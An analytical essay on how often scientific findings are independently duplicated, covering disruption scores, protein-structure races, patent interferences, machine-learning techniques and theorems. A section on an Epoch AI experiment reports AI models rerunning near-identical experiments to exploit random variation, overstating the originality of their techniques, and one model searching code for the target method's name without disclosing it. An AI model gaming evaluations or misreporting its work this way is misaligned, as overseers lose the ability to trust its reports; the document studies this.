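In 1964 François Englert and Robert Brout proposed a mechanism that gives elementary particles their mass, and a few weeks later Peter Higgs independently published the same idea. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn report in *Measuring Disruption and Simultaneous Discoveries* that Englert and Brout's paper has a disruption score of 0.15, in the top 3 percent, while Higgs's scores −0.27, in the bottom 0.1 percent. Teams at Stanford and Brookhaven independently found the J/psi particle in 1974, and the Stanford team's paper is also in the bottom 0.1 percent.

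Kim and colleagues therefore proposed the *embedding disruptiveness measure*, which uses the whole citation network. A computer takes many random walks along the citations, forwards and backwards in time, and uses them to give each paper two vectors, or lists of numbers. The past vector describes the work that led to the paper, and the future vector describes the work that followed. The measure is

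1 − cos(**f**, **p**),

where **f** is the future vector, **p** is the past vector and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. It is near 0 when later research continues in the same direction as before, and it rises towards 2 as the directions diverge. Both of the 1964 papers score 0.96.

Duplicates can lower the disruption scores of enough papers to matter. Kim and colleagues examined 57 physics papers that journal editors had chosen as milestones but that ranked in the bottom tenth by disruption index. For 25 of them, the low score came from citations between simultaneous discoverers or between parts of a single team's series.

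This makes it hard to check whether disruptive papers have fewer duplicates than others. Twins that cite each other get low disruption scores partly because they are twins, so disruptive papers would seem to have fewer duplicates even if disruptive and ordinary ideas were equally easy to duplicate. Li and colleagues' study has the same problem. Its minimum score of 0.2 excludes both 1964 papers, even though they are a much clearer case of independent duplication than most pairs that displaced the same reference.

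The error can go the other way when someone unknowingly rediscovers an old result and gives it a new name. They won't cite the original, and neither will readers who learn the result from the new paper, so the duplicate gets a high disruption score. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (Newig et al., 2026) argues that high scores in the social sciences usually reflect relabelled ideas, missing citations and subfields that don't read each other.

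### Why 34 out of 80 is not a rate

In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim and colleagues found possible duplicates by looking for pairs of papers with nearly the same future vector, which means the papers had nearly the same influence. Of 80 highly cited candidates, 34 (43 percent) acknowledged an independent twin. The share can't be applied to all papers, because the method had already picked out papers that resembled another paper.

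Taking 43 percent of all the candidates wouldn't give a reliable count either. Authors are probably more likely to mention a rival discovery if it is famous, so the success rate among obscure candidates could be much lower. On the other hand, nobody knows how many duplicates the method missed.

Two papers can also have similar influence without being independent. Kim and colleagues' list of famous simultaneous discoveries pairs a 1964 paper by Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn with a 1965 paper by Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, so Kohn co-wrote both. It also pairs the Stanford J/psi paper with the same team's report of a second particle. In their summary of the research, Kim and colleagues count 64 of the 80 cases as genuine simultaneous discoveries. Pairs like these, which a single team produced, presumably account for part of the difference between 64 and 34.

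### Is the fall with team size real?

Critics have also questioned whether small teams are more disruptive. Papers cite more references than they used to, a trend researchers call citation inflation, and larger teams cite more than smaller ones. A longer reference list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, which lowers the paper's disruption score even if the ideas are the same. If each reference has an independent 5 percent chance of appearing in a given later paper, 40 percent of later papers will cite at least one of 10 references, but 79 percent will cite at least one of 30.

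Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, found that the decline in average disruption since 1995 shrank to the level of noise after they adjusted for citation inflation. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, applied the same objection to team size, using 47 million papers. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were about as long as those in single-author papers. Disruption then rose with team size instead of falling.

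This shows how much the result depends on reference lists, but it doesn't establish that large teams are more disruptive. Deleting references raises a paper's score, and large teams lost the most references, so the procedure could have produced some of the rise. Huang and Xie call the procedure a diagnostic rather than a causal test. They also devised a version of the index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. Scores on this version rise from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

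The new version of the index is much better at recognising celebrated work. A randomly chosen prize-winning or milestone paper outscores a randomly chosen ordinary one between 94 and 98 percent of the time, depending on the award. With the original index, the figure is between 26 and 79 percent, so for some awards it does worse than chance. But a heavily cited paper will usually attract more citations than most of its references, so the new score may partly measure popularity, which would favour larger teams because they get more citations.

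Li and colleagues reply that the fame of a paper's most-cited reference lowers its score, not the number of references. They split the index into two parts. The first is (*F* − *B*)/(*F* + *B*), the balance between people who cite the paper alone and people who cite it with its references. The second depends on how many more citations the top reference has than the paper. With both parts held fixed, the length of the reference list no longer affects the score. However, a longer list changes the first part directly, so holding that part fixed removes the effect that the critics are worried about. In the example with 5 percent chances, the first part falls from 0.2 with 10 references to −0.57 with 30.

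A separate dispute concerns missing data. If a database has lost all of a paper's references, no later paper can appear to cite them, so the paper gets the maximum disruption score of 1. Holst and colleagues argued that such errors, which are more common in older records, explain the decline in disruption over time. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), by the researchers who had reported the decline, replies that it remains under Holst and colleagues' own statistical model, and that Holst and colleagues' data contain three times as many papers without references as its own. It also points to measures based on text instead of citations. Li and colleagues avoid the worst errors by leaving out papers with no recorded references, but this doesn't help when only some references are missing.

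*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) describes the team-size question as unsettled, and Huang and Xie's later work probably hasn't settled it. If Huang and Xie are right, the inference about small teams loses its premise. Even if Wu and colleagues are right, disruptive papers aren't necessarily hard to replace.

### Duplicates at both ends of the scale

Well-known duplicates have scores across much of the range.

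| Paper | Disruption index | Independent counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Turing on computable numbers | 0.22 | Church |
| Englert and Brout on the origin of mass | 0.15 | Higgs |
| Public consortium's draft of the human genome, 2001 | −0.005 | The company Celera's draft, published the same month |
| Higgs on the origin of mass | −0.27 | Englert and Brout |
| Bose–Einstein condensate, 1995 | −0.58 | Eric Cornell and Carl Wieman's group, a few months earlier |

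The table can't show whether disruptive papers are duplicated less often, because the scores come from different databases and all five papers were included because they have counterparts. It does show that papers with either positive or negative scores can have duplicates. Watson and Crick's paper on the double helix has a more extreme score, 0.88. Although it had only two authors, Crick thought someone else would have found the structure within two or three years.

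A high disruption score can mean that later researchers treated a paper as a new starting point and seldom went back to earlier work, which helps in judging how much the paper shaped its field. But how soon someone else would have provided a similar starting point depends on who was working on the problem before the paper appeared, and later citations don't record that.

To test whether small teams have ideas that others would not, researchers would have to identify duplicates without using the disruption index, for example by comparing what the papers claim and when each group began. They could then compare small and large teams that made the same kind of contribution in specialties of similar size. If small teams do have such ideas, they should have fewer duplicates even when just as many groups could have competed with them.

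## Findings from shared instruments and data

Structural biologists keep dated records of what each team found, so researchers can look for duplicates in the field without relying on citations. They can also use the records to test the simplest explanation for duplicated findings, which is that a new instrument or dataset lets many people answer a question that nobody could answer before, and they all get the same answer because it is a fact about nature. If this is right, duplication should depend on how many groups can make a measurement and how many think it worth making.

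### How teams solve a protein

Biologists can read the order of a protein's amino acids fairly easily, but the shape the chain folds into is much harder to work out. That shape matters for designing drugs and vaccines. Most teams use X-ray crystallography. They make a concentrated solution of the protein, try to grow crystals from it, and take the crystals to a synchrotron, a large accelerator that produces intense X-rays. The crystal scatters the X-rays into a pattern of spots. The team uses the spots to build a map of the protein's electrons, fits a model of the protein to it, and adjusts the model until it agrees well enough with the data.

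Growing the crystals is often the slowest part of determining a protein's structure by crystallography, and it involves a lot of trial and error. Changing one amino acid can determine whether a protein crystallizes. Two equally good teams with the same target and method may therefore finish at very different times.

A team deposits its structure confidentially in the field's archive, the Protein Data Bank, at about the time it submits a paper. Even the journal's editors and reviewers get only a receipt. The archive usually releases the structure two to six months later, when the paper comes out.

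Hill and Stein count a race when at least two teams have deposited a structure of the same protein before the first one becomes public. Until then, only the winning team has access to its structure, so the losing team can't have copied it. Hill and Stein treat two proteins as the same if they match by at least 50 percent. They consider this threshold cautious, since biologists have suggested that a 30 percent match is enough to model one protein on another.

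### How many structures have a rival

Clancy took the figure of 2.9 percent of proteins from a 2020 version of this research, and it is lower than the published figure of 5 percent. Between 1999 and 2017, 3,279 of 67,297 projects were in one of 1,611 late races. Hill and Stein had already reported 5 percent in a draft from June 2020. About 2.5 percent of projects lost a race, which is still close to the risk that Clancy inferred from Hagstrom's survey.

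Even 5 percent understates how often researchers duplicate new findings, because many deposits are follow-up studies of proteins already solved, which can't be in a race to be first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, looked separately at the first structure of each protein.

| Structures counted | Share in a late race |
|---|---|
| All X-ray structures up to 2018 | 3% |
| All projects, 1999–2017 | 5% |
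| First structure of each protein | 7% |
| First structures from universities and companies | 8% |
| First structures from structural-genomics groups | 3% |

(Structural-genomics groups are publicly funded teams that try to cover as wide a range of proteins as possible.)

These shares leave out many duplicates. Hill and Stein wanted races with a clear winner, so they dropped ties and near ties, including papers that a journal published side by side. They also analysed separately the teams that had collected X-ray data but had not deposited a structure by the time a rival's came out. Where the dates were good enough to identify them, there were 1,778 of these teams, compared with 979 that lost after depositing.

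If the same ratio held for first structures from universities and companies, about a fifth of them, rather than 8 percent, would have had a rival who already held data. This estimate is rough because several of the overtaken teams may have been working on the same protein, and the archive doesn't include teams that gave up without depositing anything. But it suggests that the duplication rate for a single kind of finding in a single field could be from 3 to 20 percent, depending on which findings and rivals one counts.

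### How long the wait would have been

The archive's dates also give an unusually direct measure of how replaceable a team's work is. In late races, the losing team's structure came out an average of 0.36 years after the winner's. So if the winner had never started, other biologists would have waited a little over four months for much the same result.

Teams overtaken by a rival before depositing their structures released them 2.13 years later on average. Many changed their plans after learning of the rival's work, which probably slowed them down. Compared with teams overtaken after depositing, they spent about 1.4 years longer on the project and more often put several proteins in one paper. They were also more likely to write about what the protein does, and 8 percentage points more likely to use molecular replacement, a technique that uses a known structure as the template for a new one.

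The winner's release turned some work that would probably have been duplicative into larger or different contributions. In a field without such an archive, a historian who saw only the published papers could easily mistake the first finding for a singleton.

About 85 percent of projects that lost a late race were still published, compared with 88 percent of the winners. The losing projects' papers received 21 percent fewer citations over five years, largely because they appeared in less prominent journals. Among papers in the same journal, the gap was only 4 percent.

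Structural biologists expect scooping to be more common and more damaging than it is. In Hill and Stein's survey of 822 of them, the average estimate of the chance of being scooped between submission and publication was 27 percent, when the true figure was about 3 percent. They also expected a scooped paper to lose 59 percent of its citations. Only 9 percent of the people contacted replied, and those worried about being scooped may have been more likely to reply. Still, the survey weakens Merton's argument that scientists' haste is evidence of close rivals. Scientists in a secretive field can't easily find out how many rivals they have, so they may hurry because they overestimate the danger.

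### Which proteins attract rivals

Most first structures had no rival close enough to count as a late race, although teams across the field use the same methods. Hill and Stein wanted to know how much a protein's importance explains why some structures had close rivals and others didn't. To judge importance only by what biologists knew before starting work, they trained a statistical model to predict how highly cited a structure's paper would be from facts such as the species, the gene, the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They called this prediction the protein's *potential*.

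They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this ranking with those at the 10th. About 6 percent of the low-potential structures were in a race, and the share was nearly 4 percentage points higher for the high-potential ones, an increase of more than 60 percent.

Clancy reports, from the same research, that the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many deposits as the median group. This ratio is a good measure of how unevenly biologists spread their attention, but it doesn't count independent rivals. The average group has six deposits, and many of them come from people who had already seen the first structure.

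Potential and the year of deposit together explain only about 1 percent of the variation in which proteins had races. Any predictor would do badly because races are so rare, and predicted citations are an imperfect measure of what biologists considered important. Chance presumably matters too, since a team may have a rival on an obscure protein and none on a famous one.

The structure of the coronavirus spike protein is an extreme case of a finding whose importance was obvious in advance. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and any well-equipped laboratory could use it to make the protein. Researchers at the University of Texas and the US National Institutes of Health published the structure in February, and a group at the University of Washington published its own less than a month later.

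The structural-genomics groups provide the best evidence that shared instruments alone are not enough to cause duplication. They used X-ray crystallography, as other groups did, but chose less familiar proteins, with an average of 2.2 earlier papers each, versus 6.7 for other groups' proteins. Three percent of their first structures were in a race, compared with 8 percent for other groups.

Part of that gap may come from how a race is defined. These groups often release a structure without waiting to write a paper, which leaves rivals less time to deposit theirs before it becomes public. Even so, the comparison is within one field and one kind of contribution, unlike comparisons between whole disciplines.

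### What racing does to the result

Teams working on an important protein have more reason to hurry, and Hill and Stein found that they work faster. High-potential structures went from data collection to deposit about two and a half months faster than low-potential ones, which took about 1.8 years. They were also less accurate, scoring 0.7 standard deviations lower on an index that combined three measures of quality: how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the model predicts data that the team had set aside, and how many of the chain's bond angles are implausible.

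Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins have worse structures because they are harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, removed only about a tenth of the gap. Their 2024 draft of *Race to the Bottom* also compares human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins attract more competition and are slightly simpler on average, yet their structures were more than 0.2 standard deviations worse. Among structural-genomics groups, which have less reason to race, quality fell less steeply as potential rose.

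The evidence on speed is weaker. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the difference in quality remained, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

If the first structure of an important protein is often rough, later work on the same protein is less redundant than it looks. Hill and Stein found that later deposits eventually made up most of the lost quality. They estimated that these improvements had cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, because improving a structure usually means repeating the whole experiment. In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), Hill recommends balancing competition with programmes that pay laboratories to work through lists of proteins without pressing them to write many papers.

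### Two teams and the expanding universe

Two teams of astronomers independently discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Both had set out in the 1990s to measure how quickly gravity was slowing it. Saul Perlmutter led the Supernova Cosmology Project, and Brian Schmidt led the High-Z Supernova Search Team. Both teams looked for a type of exploding star whose true brightness astronomers can estimate, so that its apparent brightness reveals its distance. In 1998 both reported that the distant explosions were fainter than they would be if the expansion were slowing.

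The two teams were asking the same question, though neither expected the answer, and anyone who carefully measured enough distant supernovae would have found it. A surprising result like this can therefore have more than one finder, even though Kuhn's distinction between expected and surprising discoveries might suggest otherwise.

These two results were less independent than two protein structures solved confidentially, because the teams knew about each other, used some of the same telescopes, and compared their distant supernovae with some of the same nearby ones. An error in the nearby measurements could have skewed both results. Groups can also duplicate a finding without sharing equipment, as two groups did in 1974 when they discovered the J/psi particle with different kinds of accelerator.

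### When one team has the data to itself

Observatories often give the astronomers who planned an observation sole use of the data for a time. When the James Webb Space Telescope began work in 2022, the usual period was a year, but some early programmes had no exclusive period. That July, about a week after the first of these data became public, groups led by Rohan Naidu and Marco Castellano posted papers within a day of each other announcing the same two candidates for extremely distant galaxies. Both groups had used the same public images. Under the usual rule, only the team that planned the observations could have made the discovery that month.

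One case can't show how much open data raise the duplication rate, but an exclusive period could make a finding look less replaceable than it is. If a team has sole use of its images for a year and publishes a discovery in that time, the discovery is recorded as a singleton because nobody else had a chance to make it. Anyone could have found it after the year ended if the team had overlooked it.

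Crystallographers once had an informal version of exclusive access, avoiding projects they knew someone else had under way. This custom broke down as their field grew and became more competitive. Private results, unlike private raw data, tend to cause duplication rather than prevent it. Today the archive keeps finished structures confidential until publication, so rivals carry on with work that somebody has already completed.

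### The only laboratory with liquid helium

Sole access can last much longer than a year when it depends on something other laboratories can't do. In July 1908 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes's laboratory in Leiden became the first to liquefy helium, which boils about four degrees above absolute zero. In April 1911 Gilles Holst, who worked there, was measuring the electrical resistance of mercury at these temperatures when it suddenly vanished. This was the discovery of superconductivity. The next laboratory to liquefy helium was John McLennan's in Toronto, in January 1923, and one in Berlin followed in 1925. Leiden was the only laboratory that could do this research for about fourteen and a half years, nearly twelve of them after the discovery.

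Other physicists were interested in the same question. James Dewar, in London, had tried to liquefy helium and had measured how the resistance of metals falls as they cool. Lord Kelvin had suggested that resistance would rise again near absolute zero. The question also had a single, recognisable answer. But the coldest liquid available elsewhere was liquid hydrogen, and no pure metal superconducts at that temperature.

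How soon others would have discovered superconductivity depends on whether one imagines removing Onnes or his whole Leiden laboratory. If Onnes had retired in 1910, his colleagues would probably have found it soon anyway, because they were already measuring metals at very low temperatures. If the laboratory had never existed, superconductivity would probably not have been found until the 1920s, and perhaps later without Leiden's example to follow.

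Superconductivity was a data-driven finding, but for more than a decade nobody outside Leiden had the equipment to duplicate it. Many laboratories had the equipment to find X-rays before Röntgen did, but nobody was looking for them. A duplication rate for data-driven findings will therefore be high if most of the sample consists of well-known targets that common equipment can reach, such as the shape of a protein, and low if it contains many accidental discoveries or results from unique instruments. Someone who compared this rate with the rate for theorems or concepts could easily mistake a difference in access to equipment, or in how obvious the importance of the target was, for a difference between kinds of contribution.

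## Techniques in engineering and machine learning

Several different devices can do the same job, whereas a protein has one shape. Whether two inventors have duplicated a technique therefore depends on whether duplication means building the same thing or only meeting the same need. Patent examiners make this judgement routinely, because the law protects only new inventions, and their records cover millions of techniques. Machine learning has no examiners, but its researchers often name others who reached a method at about the same time.

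### Disputes over who invented first

Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, rather than the first to apply. When two groups applied for patents on essentially the same invention, the patent office opened an *interference*, a proceeding to determine who had invented it first. Clancy uses data from Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds on all 1,329 interference decisions between 1998 and 2014. Decisions usually take a few years, so Clancy compares them with the 6.3 million successful applications filed between 1996 and 2012. That comes to one interference for about every 4,700 patents, or 0.02 percent.

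Clancy counts every decision as a case of independent duplication, which is too broad. In 3.5 percent of cases the patent office ruled that there had been no interference. In others one side gave up, or both patents passed to the same owner, so nobody established whether the inventions were the same.

But the count also misses many inventors. Some found a rival's patent and never applied, and presumably many narrowed their applications to avoid a dispute. Others had the same idea five years later, when there was no question of who came first.

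### Patents that block later applications

Late reinventions leave a record if a patent examiner rejects the later application for lack of novelty. Clancy reports that Cotropia and Schwartz studied 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners cited slightly more than 200,000 of them, about 14 percent, as grounds for rejecting an application filed between 2008 and 2017.

Such a rejection doesn't mean that someone had reinvented the whole invention. A patent usually contains several claims, and the examiner may object to only one. Applicants also have reason to claim too much at first and narrow their claims if the examiner objects.

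To estimate how many of these were closer matches, Clancy looked at how often a rejection might have ended the application. In a separate set of 1.4 million applications, examiners rejected 56 percent at some point for lack of novelty, and 32 percent never became patents. Even if lack of novelty caused every failure, at most 57 percent (32/56) of the applications rejected on that ground failed. Multiplying 14 percent by 57 percent gives 8 percent of patents reinvented over a decade, or about 0.8 percent a year.

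| Measure | Share of patents | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Interferences | 0.02% | Formal disputes over who invented first |
| Clancy's estimate of reinvention | Up to 8% in a decade | Overlaps that might have ended the later application |
| Patents cited against a later application | 14% in a decade | Overlaps with at least one claim |

The interference figure is hundreds of times lower than the others mainly because it counts only near ties that led to a formal dispute. The 14 percent figure counts any overlap, even partial, that an examiner noticed over ten years.

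The 8 percent isn't quite the upper bound Clancy presents it as, because a single patent can block several applications. If each cited patent had blocked two applications, and each application had an independent 57 percent chance of failing, then 82 percent of the cited patents would have ended at least one application, raising the estimate to about 11 percent. The data also leave out the period when rivals were most likely to be at work, because the later applications date from 2008 onwards. For a patent issued in 1999, they miss roughly the first nine years.

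On the other hand, some of the later applicants weren't independent. As Clancy points out, someone might read about an invention and adapt it, but fail to make the adaptation different enough. Before 2000 the office kept applications secret until it granted a patent, so later applicants couldn't look up pending ones. It now publishes most applications 18 months after filing, and Lück and colleagues found that this change reduced the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5 to 15 percent. So secrecy seems to explain only a small part of the overlap. In the other cases the applicant could have found the earlier invention, though many people search patents badly or not at all.

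Cotropia and Schwartz also found that examiners more often cited valuable patents, such as those that other patents cite heavily or that their owners pay to renew. This fits the evidence from proteins that important targets attract more rivals. But examiners probably know the valuable patents better, which would produce the same pattern without extra rivals.

### The variational autoencoder

Patent records can show that two inventions overlap, but they seldom explain how each inventor got there. Machine-learning papers sometimes do.

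In December 2013 Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, posted a paper introducing the variational autoencoder. Less than a month later Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra, at DeepMind, posted essentially the same technique. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses data, such as an image, into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the data from them. The variational version picks those numbers partly at random, which lets it also generate new images. But training requires calculating how a small change to each part of the network would affect the error, and the random step makes this calculation difficult.

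Both groups got around this by writing each random number as

*z* = *μ* + *σ* × *ε*,

where *ε* is noise from a fixed distribution, and the network computes *μ* and *σ*. Training can then adjust *μ* and *σ* without having to change the noise. Kingma and Welling acknowledged in their paper that the other group had worked independently.

The two groups duplicated each other's work in fairly fine detail, sharing the purpose, the general design and the mathematical trick that made it work. In 2014, Kingma and Welling presented their paper at ICLR, and the DeepMind group presented theirs at ICML.

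### Models that teach themselves

A more recent case involves a method for training language models, which write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, they assign a probability to every possible next token. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, the model gets one score for its whole answer, and that score doesn't show which step went wrong. Distillation gives guidance at every token by training the model to match a teacher's probabilities, but the teacher is usually a stronger model, and one may not be available.

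In January 2026 two groups published a way for a model to be its own teacher. The model first answers a question. Then the same model gets the question again with some extra information, such as a correct solution, and calculates how probable it now finds each possible token at every point in its original answer. Training moves its uninformed probabilities towards its informed ones. For a question *x*, extra information *c* and an answer with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces the sum over every position *n* of

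*D*( *p*(· | *x*, *c*, *y*₍<*n*₎), *p*(· | *x*, *y*₍<*n*₎) ),

where *y*₍<*n*₎ is the answer up to that position and *D* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used worked solutions from an existing dataset of mathematics problems as the extra information. The team was at the University of California, Los Angeles, the University of Hong Kong and Meta. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) used feedback on the model's own attempts, such as the error message from a crashed program, or a correct answer from another try. The team, mostly at ETH Zurich, named its version SDPO, for self-distillation policy optimization.

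The groups agreed less about the details. Hübotter and colleagues recommend a symmetric version of *D* because it makes training more stable. When Zhao and colleagues tried a symmetric version on their smallest model, its accuracy on a set of competition problems rose only from 36.7 to 36.9 percent after 50 training steps. An asymmetric version raised it to 43.9 percent. Zhao and colleagues also kept the teacher fixed as the original model, while Hübotter and colleagues let it change gradually during training. The two papers therefore share a general method but differ in details needed to implement it.

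There is good evidence that the groups worked independently, though it comes mostly from the researchers themselves. Hübotter began the project in summer 2025 and credits a colleague's remark about distillation for the idea. Each group cites the other and describes its work as concurrent. The groups had read much of the same research, including a 2022 paper by Snell and colleagues in which a model with extra information teaches a copy of itself that lacks that information. This shared source makes the coincidence less surprising, as with Darwin and Wallace, who had both read Malthus.

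Hübotter and colleagues mention another concurrent project, from 2025, in which Chen and colleagues used the same approach in simple grid worlds. The references in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) include two more papers from the same few weeks. One, on continual learning, has Hübotter among its four authors, and its lead author also worked on SDPO, so it isn't an independent discovery. The other, by Penaloza and colleagues, appeared in February. That makes five papers but at most four independent groups, so counting similar papers without checking their authors would overstate the duplication. According to the references in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026), ICML accepted three of them for its 2026 conference, along with Zhao and colleagues' paper.

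Without Hübotter's group, researchers would still have had a method for learning from worked solutions that January. A method for learning from error messages might have come later, though probably not much later, since it only requires changing the teacher's input.

### Are duplicates rarer in AI than in physics?

These cases show that machine-learning researchers sometimes duplicate techniques within weeks, but not how often they do so. Huang's study of papers submitted to ICLR is the most direct attempt to measure the rate. Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is about ten times rarer in AI than in physics, which seems hard to reconcile with these cases. That conclusion depends on how Huang narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible pairs to four.

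| Stage | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same year and nearly the same influence on later papers | 483,809 |
| No authors in common | 482,850 |
| At least three citations to each paper from other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Both papers have a clear topic | 162 |
| Both papers have the same topic | 4 |

The huge number at the top doesn't mean much, since many pairs look alike only because the papers have so few citations that their measured influence is mostly noise. One of the two closest matches pairs a paper on networks with one on a statistical regression method.

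Nearly all of the reduction comes from requiring three citations, which excludes most ICLR papers whether or not they have duplicates. Only 12,831 of the 36,113 papers have at least one citation from another ICLR paper. More than half of the papers date from 2024 and 2025, so they had little time to collect any. The four remaining pairs therefore can't be treated as a rate out of all 36,113 papers.

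Huang then tested whether pairs were real simultaneous discoveries. A pair passed if neither paper cited the other and at least a fifth of the papers citing the less-cited one also cited its partner. Of the 162 pairs, 115 passed, but only four of the 162 are on the same topic, so at least 111 of those that passed are on different topics. Automatic sorting into topics may have separated a few real duplicates, but is unlikely to have separated most. Passing seems to show that two papers interest the same readers, which is much weaker than showing that they made the same contribution.

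Huang names one same-topic pair as the first confirmed simultaneous discovery at ICLR. Both papers are from 2023 and concern robots that handle objects. Judging by their titles, one is about learning the key lengths that determine whether an object will fit somewhere, and the other presents a benchmark for safe robot hands. If so, they aren't duplicates in any ordinary sense, and fewer than four of the pairs could be duplicates.

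The test would also have rejected the papers from Zhao's and Hübotter's groups, which cite each other, even if both had gone to ICLR instead of ICML. Huang's search would have missed the variational autoencoder too, because only one of the two papers went to ICLR.

Huang found 562 pairs in the original pool in which one paper cites the other, and the test rejects all of them as dependent. Most of them probably are dependent, but papers that acknowledge concurrent work would likely be in this group too. Reading the sentences that contain those citations and counting how many describe the other paper as concurrent would test Huang's claim better than the four pairs that survived.

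Huang's explanation, that researchers post their papers quickly, could still be partly right. A rival who is six months behind will see the result and build on it or do something else, so fast publication would reduce the number of completed duplicates without making any technique harder to replace. It wouldn't prevent many duplicates when the groups are only weeks apart, as in both cases above.

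### Asking AI models to rediscover a technique

Researchers can test whether a technique would be found without its original discoverer by giving the problem to an AI model that hasn't seen the answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, in which the technique to match was SDPO.

Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. It had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing method, run the experiments and write up the result. A technique other than SDPO was acceptable if it improved performance by as much.

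Neither model's technique came close to matching SDPO's gain. Sol's achieved 35 percent of it on a generous assessment, but made training much slower. The figure fell to 15 percent after accounting for the slowdown and counting only the work that followed the rules. Sol's gain also seems to have come from older methods it already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to benefit from random variation, and both overstated the originality of their techniques in their write-ups.

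The two failures are compatible with at least two human groups having published the central idea of SDPO in the same month. Many researchers were working on training methods, and nobody knows how many of them tried something similar and failed. Two attempts are also too few to distinguish a 30 percent chance of success from a 1 percent chance, since even at 30 percent both would fail about half the time. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that SDPO was obvious to anyone with the right knowledge and enough computing power.

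The scores also depend on how well a model implements the idea. In a separate test, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and the model still didn't match the original result. Fable 5.1, a newer model that had probably seen the paper in training, tried to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several experiments gave poor results. A model could therefore come up with the right technique, implement it badly and get the same low score as one that never came up with it. The same presumably happens to people, so some researchers may have had the idea for SDPO, got poor results and published nothing.

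### Hints and copying

GPT-6 Astra, another newer model, did best by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO, but Owen and Bye report that the model searched the starting code for that name. Someone who saw only the write-up might have taken this for an independent rediscovery. Epoch AI had a record of everything the model did, whereas historians usually have to rely on what inventors chose to say about their sources.

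Smaller hints can matter too. In 1609 Galileo heard that someone in the Netherlands had made a device for seeing distant things, and he soon built his own telescope. He worked out much of the design himself, but he might never have tried if he hadn't already known that such a device was possible and worth building.

Some tests of AI models give this kind of hint on purpose. Prime Intellect asks AI agents to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in as few steps as possible. The agents start from a method that needs 3,290 steps, and people have already claimed a record of 2,600. The agents don't see the record-breaking method, but they know that something better than their starting point exists. An agent that finds a better method has shown that it can solve the problem when it knows there is a solution, but not that it would have kept looking otherwise.

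Epoch AI revealed less, but it still chose the problem and supplied a score to improve, whereas Hübotter and colleagues had to decide that the lack of detailed feedback was worth working on. In *shadow evaluations*, researchers give an agent the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, so part of the original research is already done for it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents in these evaluations still lack creativity and judgement, among other things. If agents struggle even when given the question, their results provide little evidence of how often anyone would have thought to ask it.

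AI companies also keep many of their training methods secret. As with confidential protein structures, rivals can't find out that the work has already been done, so the companies may be duplicating one another's techniques quite often. But when two companies use the same method, outsiders usually can't tell whether they developed it separately or one learned it from an employee who moved. Dated internal records could show which happened, as the archive's deposit dates do for proteins.

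Small improvements are much easier to arrive at independently than new techniques. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, mostly adjusted the existing method rather than adding new ideas. That method made 10.5 passes through the data, and every run of both models cut this to between 9 and 9.75. Almost any competent engineer might try the same thing, because the number of passes is an obvious setting to adjust and a timed run shows at once whether the change helped. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be among separate engineers, because every run of a given model starts with exactly the same knowledge and habits.

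## Mathematical theorems

Two mathematicians who prove the same theorem have established exactly the same statement, whereas inventors can argue about whether two devices are the same. Many mathematical problems are also public, so outsiders know the goal before anyone reaches it. A correct proof settles the question, while biologists may keep refining a protein's structure for years. Famous conjectures should therefore often be proved independently by more than one person, except where only a few specialists know the methods.

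### Statements, proofs and theories

Mathematicians can duplicate a statement without duplicating its proof. According to the prime number theorem, the number of primes up to *x* is close to *x*/ln *x* when *x* is large, with a ratio that approaches 1. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin each proved it using functions of complex numbers. Half a century later, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found proofs that avoid those functions. The theorem was already proven, so their contribution was a new kind of proof. Their work wasn't fully independent, because each used the other's results, and they disputed the credit.

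Mathematicians can also reach the same theorem from different theories. In the 1920s Kurt Reidemeister, and separately James Alexander and his student Garland Briggs at Princeton, proved that two drawings show the same knot exactly when a series of moves, each of one of three simple kinds, turns one into the other. Whitty thinks Reidemeister's study of networks influenced him, while Alexander's approach was more algebraic. Whether this case counts as a multiple discovery may therefore depend on whether one counts theorems or ways of thinking about knots.

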